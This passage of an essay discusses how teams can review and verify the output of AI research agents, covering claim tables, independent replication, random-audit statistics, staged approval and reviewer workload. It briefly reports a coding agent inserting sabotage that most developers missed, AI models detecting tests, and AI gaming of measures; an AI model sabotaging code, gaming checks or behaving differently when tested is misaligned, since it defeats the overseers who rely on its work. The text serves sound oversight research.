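| They gave harmful answers to 12% of unrelated questions, compared with 3% for the good-advice models | Grading jobs 21 to 30, file of scored answers | A program |
| The difference remains with a second grader | Grading jobs 31 to 40 | A program, once someone has approved the second grader |
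| The bad advice caused the difference | Both datasets and all the jobs above | A person, who judges whether the datasets differ in anything except quality |

A program can recompute the two rates from the file and confirm that they belong to these jobs. This catches numbers that are real but come from the wrong run, a common error in agents' papers. Inspect's logs are convenient for this check because they can be turned into tables. UK AISI's *Log Dataframes* describes functions that produce one row per evaluation, question, message or event, each with an identifier that can be cited in a claim.

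The last row is harder. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) compares the links that agents' records need with those in PROV. Several carry over from PROV, such as the link between a job and the file it used. SUPPORT and CONTRADICT are new, because they depend on comparing the content of the evidence and the claim. Software can automatically log that job 27 produced a rate of 12%, but deciding whether that rate supports the claim "the bad advice caused the difference" is a judgment, even if an AI model makes it.

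A table of supporting evidence also makes it easy to leave out results that don't fit. The agent should have to list the results that count against each claim, as well as every job that no claim cites, with a reason for leaving it out. The launcher's numbers make it easy to check that the list is complete. If the team finds a fault in the grader after publication, it can use the links to find which claims to recheck. Mo suggests that when someone changes a dataset or an analysis, the system should flag everything that depends on it.

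Kwa expects something similar to become standard at METR. If agents remain less than perfectly reliable, he thinks their most valuable output will be evidence that their code meets the specification. This could include tests, a description that makes the work easier to reproduce, and a note of where the code implements each line of the design document. In the bad-advice experiment, the note would link the plan's coherence threshold of 50 to the line of the script that applies it. A reviewer could check that link in a minute instead of searching through the code. In METR's exercise, Cunningham imagined asking for a report in which an independent agent had audited each claim and marked it with a tick or a cross. Both ideas come from a simulation of future agents, so nobody yet knows how much time they would save.

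In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agent supplied code for every result and a single script to reproduce them all, although it left the files in a sprawling set of folders. The researchers released the expert reviews, the project files and the logs, but held back the detailed logs and the agent's paper for the question whose original paper was still confidential.

The experts still objected to the choice of data and to conclusions that went beyond the evidence, and rerunning a script doesn't reveal either problem. The records did make a detailed diagnosis possible, since the researchers could see in the logs when each agent had given up its better ideas.

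### Replication by a fresh agent

Every measure so far examines the original experiment. An independent replication tests the claim again, and agents can do much of the work. The researcher gives a fresh agent the specification but no access to the first agent's files, including its code, results and report. A model from another company is preferable because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

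If the specification includes the original test questions and grader, the second agent will repeat any flaw in them. But if it is only "test whether bad advice is harmful", the two agents may run experiments too different to compare. One solution is to replicate in two steps. The new agent first writes its own code but keeps the original data, questions and grader, which tests the code. It then also creates its own questions and chooses its own grader, which tests whether the finding depends on the original ones.

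The researcher should decide what counts as agreement before seeing the second result. For the first step, the results might count as agreeing if the difference between the bad-advice and good-advice models is within 3 points of the original difference. For the second step, new questions could easily change the rates, so a difference of at least 5 points in the same direction might be enough.

Agreement between the two agents is weaker evidence if they would make the same mistake. Suppose 70% of claims like this one are true, and a replication confirms a true claim 90% of the time. The table shows the probability that the claim is true, given the replication's result.

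| | If it agrees | If it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| It confirms 10% of false claims | 95% | 21% |
| It confirms 50% of false claims, because the agents share weaknesses | 81% | 32% |

Agreement between two agents with the same weaknesses is only modest evidence that they are right. Disagreement is informative whether or not the agents share weaknesses, but it doesn't show which one is wrong.

To find out why two agents got different results, the researcher can swap one part of the experiment at a time. Suppose the first agent reports 12% harmful answers and the second reports 4%, a gap too large to be chance. The researcher runs the second agent's grader on the first agent's saved answers, and the rate falls from 12% to 5%. Most of the gap must then come from the graders, so a person should read some of the answers they disagree on. If the rate had stayed near 12%, the researcher would next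 put the first agent's questions to the second agent's models. These swaps are quick only if both agents kept their answers and models, which is another reason to save them.

Sometimes neither agent has made a mistake. If the specification didn't define how to count a rude but harmless answer, both graders may have followed it and still produced different rates. The finding then depends on a definition that nobody had settled, and the team should narrow its claim or report both rates.

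A replication uses at least as much computing power as the part of the experiment it repeats, and a person must spend time explaining any disagreement. It also can't correct a specification written to answer the wrong question, because both agents receive the same specification.

The evidence for this design is indirect. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with a different model and different agent software, they saw nearly all the same failures, so one company's model or one faulty program is unlikely to explain their finding. Changing both at once was a sensible way to test whether the finding would hold, but if the second agent had succeeded, they would have needed more runs to learn which change was responsible. The study did not test whether a fresh agent can catch another agent's scientific errors.

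### Do more records mean more to read?

All these measures give reviewers more material, and they already have too little time to check reports. Inspect's logs alone can reach several gigabytes. If reviewers had to read everything, better records would make the bottleneck worse.

But reviewers can search the records. They might start with the plan, the amendments, the results of the known-answer tests and the claim table, which could fit on a few pages. They would open a log only to check something specific, such as why an unused job failed. Inspect can load a short summary of each question without the full transcript, or select only the questions that caused errors. UK AISI's *Analysis* also lists tools that scan transcripts for problems such as a badly configured test environment.

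*DiscoveryAgent* offers some evidence that this works. The researchers took 50 claims from the system's final report on classifying stars, falsified 25 of them, and asked an AI auditor to find the false ones. They scored the auditor with F1, which combines the share of its warnings that were right with the share of false claims it caught. It scored 0.965 out of 1 when it had the system's full records, but only 0.268 when it had just the report, because it missed most of the false claims.

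The organisation of the records mattered as well as the amount. Auditors did worse on the records of two other research agents, even though those records often contained the relevant evidence. In one case, the evidence was scattered across separate experiments, and all three auditors missed that the report had dropped a warning about using the same data both to choose a model and to evaluate it. Keeping all the records in one large folder may therefore help very little.

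The researchers also gave eight human reviewers up to an hour each to find planted errors in a paper that described an agent's work. Four had the paper and the code, and found an average of 0.25 planted errors. The other four also had the system's records and an AI auditor that could search them, and found an average of 3.5. The extra records didn't slow these reviewers down, probably in large part because of the AI auditor.

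Eight people are a very small sample, and the researchers were testing their own system. The study also doesn't separate the benefit of the records from the benefit of the auditor. In both tests, the planted errors misrepresented what the records showed, so searching the records was bound to help. Errors caused by a biased grader or a poor set of test questions would not contradict the records.

The reviewers with the auditor also reported more problems, 33 compared with 21. Only 14 of the 33 matched a planted error. The other 19 could be real flaws or false alarms, and someone would have to spend time finding out which. In one session, the auditor reported a numerical error and withdrew the claim only after the reviewer pointed to a figure that contradicted it.

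## How should a research team spend its reviewers' hours?

Good records shorten each check, but a team whose agents produce more results than people can read still has to choose which results to check and how thoroughly. It can use its reviewers' hours where they prevent the most damage.

### Ranking results

The average benefit of a check is

benefit = p × k × L

where p is the chance that the result is wrong, k is the share of errors the check catches, and L is the loss if an error gets through. If L is in hours of wasted work, the team can compare the benefit with the hours the check takes. The numbers below are illustrative.

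| Result | Chance it is wrong | Hours lost if an error gets through | Check | Hours saved on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A test behind a decision to release a model | 20% | 2,000 | Independent replication: 24 hours, catches 90% | 360 |
| A surprising finding that would change the team's plans | 50% | 100 | Full review: 6 hours, catches 80% | 40 |
| A grader that five later experiments will use | 20% | 200 | Full review: 6 hours, catches 80% | 32 |
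| An exploratory run | 30% | 10 | Glance: half an hour, catches a third | 1 |

A reviewer with 40 hours can do the three thorough checks in 36 and use the other 4 to glance at eight exploratory runs. Fully reviewing an exploratory run would save 2.4 hours on average, less than half the time the review takes. Nobody can really express the harm from an unsafe release in hours, but the release test would still come first if the true loss were ten times larger.

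Estimating p and L takes judgment, though records help with L because they show which later results depend on this one. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, a personal post by a member of Apollo Research, says that most arguments for a model's safety rest on a stack of assumptions. It recommends automating work on the earliest assumptions first, and the same order makes sense for review. For example, if a model can tell when it is being tested, its good behaviour in every later test is weaker evidence of safety, so a team should check the result on whether it can tell before checking the others.

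The ranking can also go out of date. An exploratory result that a reviewer only glanced at in March may become part of the argument for a release in June. Each result should therefore carry a label showing how thoroughly someone checked it, and anyone who builds on it should ask whether that check was enough.

Staff at Anthropic already sort their work in a similar way. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. They tended to delegate work that was easy to check or had low stakes, and one said that "throwaway" debugging or research code goes straight to Claude. That is sensible for a script that makes a chart nobody will use again, but a throwaway script in a safety experiment can produce a number that informs a decision. The stakes therefore depend on the result, not on how long the code will last.

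### Random audits

Ranking directs attention to results that people already worry about. A random audit, in which reviewers fully check results picked at random, also covers results that nobody suspects.

Suppose a share e of results are flawed. One randomly chosen result is sound with probability 1 − e, and n independent choices are all sound with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one flaw is therefore

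1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If a fraction e of results are flawed, a random sample of n results has a 95% chance of including at least one flawed result when (1 − e)ⁿ is at most 0.05, so n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − e). If 5% of results are flawed, this gives 58.4, so the team has to check 59. At 6 hours each, that takes 354 hours, or nearly nine weeks of one person's time.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every flaw. If they miss a fifth of the flaws, the number of checks needed rises to 74. It also assumes a large pool of results. If there are only 100 results and 5 are flawed, 45 checks are enough, because each check removes a noticeable share of the pool.

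If all 59 results are sound, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all its agents' results are flawed, which still allows for almost 50 flawed results in every 1,000. An audit of only ten results has a 95% chance of finding a flaw only if at least about 26% of results are flawed, so a small team can't easily confirm that its agents are reliable, though an audit can reveal that they aren't.

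Random audits are worst at finding rare, grave errors. If one result in 1,000 contains a mistake that would lead a company to release a dangerous model, 59 random checks have only about a 6% chance of including one. For a 95% chance, the team would need 2,995 checks, or about nine years of full-time work. An error rate also counts a mislabelled chart and a broken safety test equally, so a low rate doesn't show how serious the worst error is. The team has to look for grave errors directly, by replicating the results that could cause the most harm if wrong.

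A random audit is still a useful test of the ranking. If reviewers fully check a few results they had planned only to glance at, and find many more flaws than expected, their estimates of p are too low.

### Approval in stages

A team can review only the finished report, or it can require approval of the question, then the design, then the result. Staged approval adds time to every project, but a team that reviews only the report loses more time when the design was bad from the start.

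In the earlier example, a sound report takes 6 hours to accept and a flawed one takes 3.5 hours to reject on average. If 3 of 10 projects have a bad design, reviewing all 10 only at the end takes 7 × 6 + 3 × 3.5 = 52.5 hours and yields 7 sound results, or 7.5 hours each. If staged approval adds 1.5 hours of early review per project and repairs all three designs, the total is 75 hours for 10 sound results, which is also 7.5 hours each. With these figures, staged approval saves reviewer time per sound result if more than 30% of designs are bad.

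Both figures assume that reviewers catch every flaw. But reviewers can miss a weak design when the report is convincing, so early review is probably somewhat more valuable than this calculation suggests. It also saves computing power when the runs need a lot of it.

The shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues suggest that agents should also need approval before dropping their main hypothesis. The agents started from reasonable hypotheses but soon gave up their best ideas, so approving the question at the start wouldn't have prevented the failures. This rule would have brought in a person while most of the time and money was still left.

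However, every approval adds a wait, because the reviewer may be busy. Kwa expects researchers to start long experiments before they know whether the project needs them. An agent could run a pilot while its design awaits approval, though this may waste some computing power. The reviewer shouldn't see the pilot's results before deciding, because exciting results may make them more forgiving of the design.

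There is little evidence on which arrangement works better. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from Microsoft, where the researchers work. The developers set limits before giving an agent a task, planned with it, watched it work and reviewed its output afterwards. They aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee of correct code. The interviews show that people who use agents heavily don't leave all the checking until the end, but the researchers didn't compare how the projects turned out.

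### How many projects one person can follow

Robotics researchers have a formula for how many robots one operator can run, called the fan-out. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) credits it to Olsen and Goodrich:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops too far, and interaction time is how long the operator needs for each visit. Earlier work estimated that one operator could manage eight to twelve robots. *FleetScape* (2026) applied essentially the same formula, which uses these two times, to drones. Each drone needed its pilot about every 263 seconds, and replanning its route took about 51 seconds.

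If an agent works for three hours and then needs an hour of a researcher's attention, the researcher can follow (3 + 1)/1 = 4 agents. Having agents work for longer raises this number only if reading time grows by a smaller factor than working time. If an agent works for nine hours and leaves three hours of reading, the researcher can still follow only (9 + 3)/3 = 4 agents.

Switching between projects lowers the limit. alexriosme's *Running five agents in parallel is being interrupted at scale* cites Parnin and Rugaber's analysis of more than 10,000 recorded sessions by 86 programmers, which found that programmers took 10 to 15 minutes to resume editing code after an interruption. If every visit to an agent takes an extra 15 minutes, the fan-out in the example falls from 4 to 3.4. It falls from 4 to 2.2 for an agent that works for 30 minutes and needs 10 minutes of attention. A researcher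 should therefore let short jobs accumulate and review them together. These figures may overstate the delay, because a researcher who chooses when to switch can finish a thought first.

Actual practice is close to these numbers. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 developers who regularly run coding agents in parallel. Eight of them usually ran three sessions at once. One developer found that when agents worked on overlapping parts of a project, reconciling their changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another.

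A person may also be able to keep more agents busy than they can judge the work of. Simon Willison, a programmer quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *New trend*, runs several agents but can focus on "reviewing and landing one significant change at a time". Osmani similarly argues in *Your parallel Agent limit* that people can supervise more agents than they can deeply understand. Both are describing personal experience with software, but the difference between supervising agents and understanding their work matters at least as much in research, where the reviewer has to understand what a result means.

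Giving one reviewer a set of related projects could reduce the time lost in switching between projects. Someone who follows five versions of the bad-advice experiment has to learn the design only once. However, if that person misunderstands how the grader works, the same mistake may get through in all five, so someone else should check the parts that the projects share.

### Interfaces for reviewers

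Long and colleagues also built a tool to make parallel work easier to supervise. It plans which tasks can run at the same time, logs and summarises each session, and shows on a dashboard which agents have finished or need an answer. In a test, 16 developers did short coding tasks with and without it.

With the tool, they completed 63% more tasks per minute and ran 3.25 agents at once at their busiest, up from 2.31. They also found it much easier to notice when an agent needed them, and 14 of the 16 preferred the tool to their usual setup. But their ratings of their control, their ability to redirect an agent and their trust in its output barely rose, and chance could explain the differences. With only 16 people, the test could have missed a modest improvement. The tool clearly helped people keep track of agents, but there is no comparable evidence that it helped them judge the agents' work.

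People can also ignore a dashboard's warnings. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with over 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice that a coding agent had inserted sabotage. Even when a monitor warned them explicitly, 56% accepted the malicious code.

One developer has prototyped an interface for alignment research. It shows the hypothesis and the work the agent agreed to deliver, provides a script that repeats each result with one click, and marks assumptions and datasets that several projects share, so a reviewer can see, for example, that a fault in one dataset would invalidate three results. The developer says no version has yet been useful enough to replace their usual way of working with agents. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that showing reviewers the right information isn't enough if they still have to do all the thinking.

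### The researcher as principal investigator

After the METR exercise, Tom Cunningham compared his role to that of a principal investigator and that of a partner at the consulting firm McKinsey. Both review other people's work, give advice and wait for the next round. He considers this arrangement very efficient, despite the risk of superficial papers. That risk worries him less with agents because they make verification easy.

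Verification by agents helps most with checks that a busy student might skip, such as recomputing every statistic in a draft before anyone senior reads it. But a paper can be superficial even if all its numbers are right, for example because it tests an easy version of the question. Avoiding that takes a senior researcher's attention, which is still scarce.

*Building AI Research Fleets* also expects every researcher to become the director of a small institution, with agents that send updates and ask for guidance. A director who answers these messages in the order they arrive will spend the day on whichever projects generate the most of them, and may never reach the top-ranked results.

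Cunningham also expects junior people to struggle to contribute, because they know less about the field. If he is right, a team may have enough reviewers today but nobody to replace them.

### How people learn to review, and whether they forget

In the post, the Apollo Research member expects safety researchers to spend less time running projects and more time defining them and evaluating the results. They will have to design measures that are hard to game and work out how an AI might be gaming them. This is one researcher's forecast, not a hiring standard, but people have usually learned the skills it describes by running experiments themselves.

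In interviews at Anthropic, one employee explained that someone who debugs a hard problem by hand reads a lot of irrelevant code but gradually learns how the whole system works. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", which only someone with experience would have recognised as a problem. Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision", in which people need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose those skills by relying on it.

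The evidence is strongest for people who are still learning. In a randomised trial by Anthropic, 52 mostly junior software engineers used an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz shortly afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill closest to reviewing. Participants who left all the coding to the assistant averaged 39%, while two who had it write the code and then asked follow-up questions averaged 86%. Those groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so this is only weak evidence that asking questions protects learning. The quiz also didn't measure what participants remembered months later.

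Other trials disagree about whether AI harms learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with 211 participants in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found in a logic-puzzle experiment that later skill depended more on how much people kept reasoning independently than on how often they asked for help. These results are easier to reconcile if the effect of AI depends on whether learners still do the thinking.

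It is less clear whether experienced people lose skills they already have. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) reviews evidence from several fields. Doctors found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their hospitals introduced AI, but in only 22.4% of those they performed without AI afterwards. Other changes over the same period could have caused the drop. Studies of pilots found that rarely practised flying skills got worse, especially mental ones such as navigation. In a decision-making task, however, people who had used AI showed no detectable loss of skill. None of these studies tested researchers who had stopped running experiments, so it is reasonable to worry that their judgment declines but too early to say that it does.

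A team can protect against skill loss by having people do some work without agents. Some Anthropic engineers occasionally solve problems by hand to maintain their skills. Google DeepMind suggests that science students may need agent-free periods of training, just as mathematics students still prove theorems unaided. A new safety researcher could run one small experiment by hand before supervising agents on similar ones.

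Reports that experts have already checked can also be used to train junior researchers. A junior researcher reviews one alone, writes down a verdict and then compares it with the experts' findings. They get feedback within a day, whereas on a real research project they might not learn for months that they had misjudged something.

Repeating the same exercise every few months, with new reports and no AI help, could show whether senior reviewers are losing their skills. With ten reviewers and five flawed reports each, a team would probably notice if the share of flaws caught fell from 80% to 50%, but not if it fell to 70%. At 6 hours a report, each round would take up to 300 hours that the team could otherwise spend checking new results.
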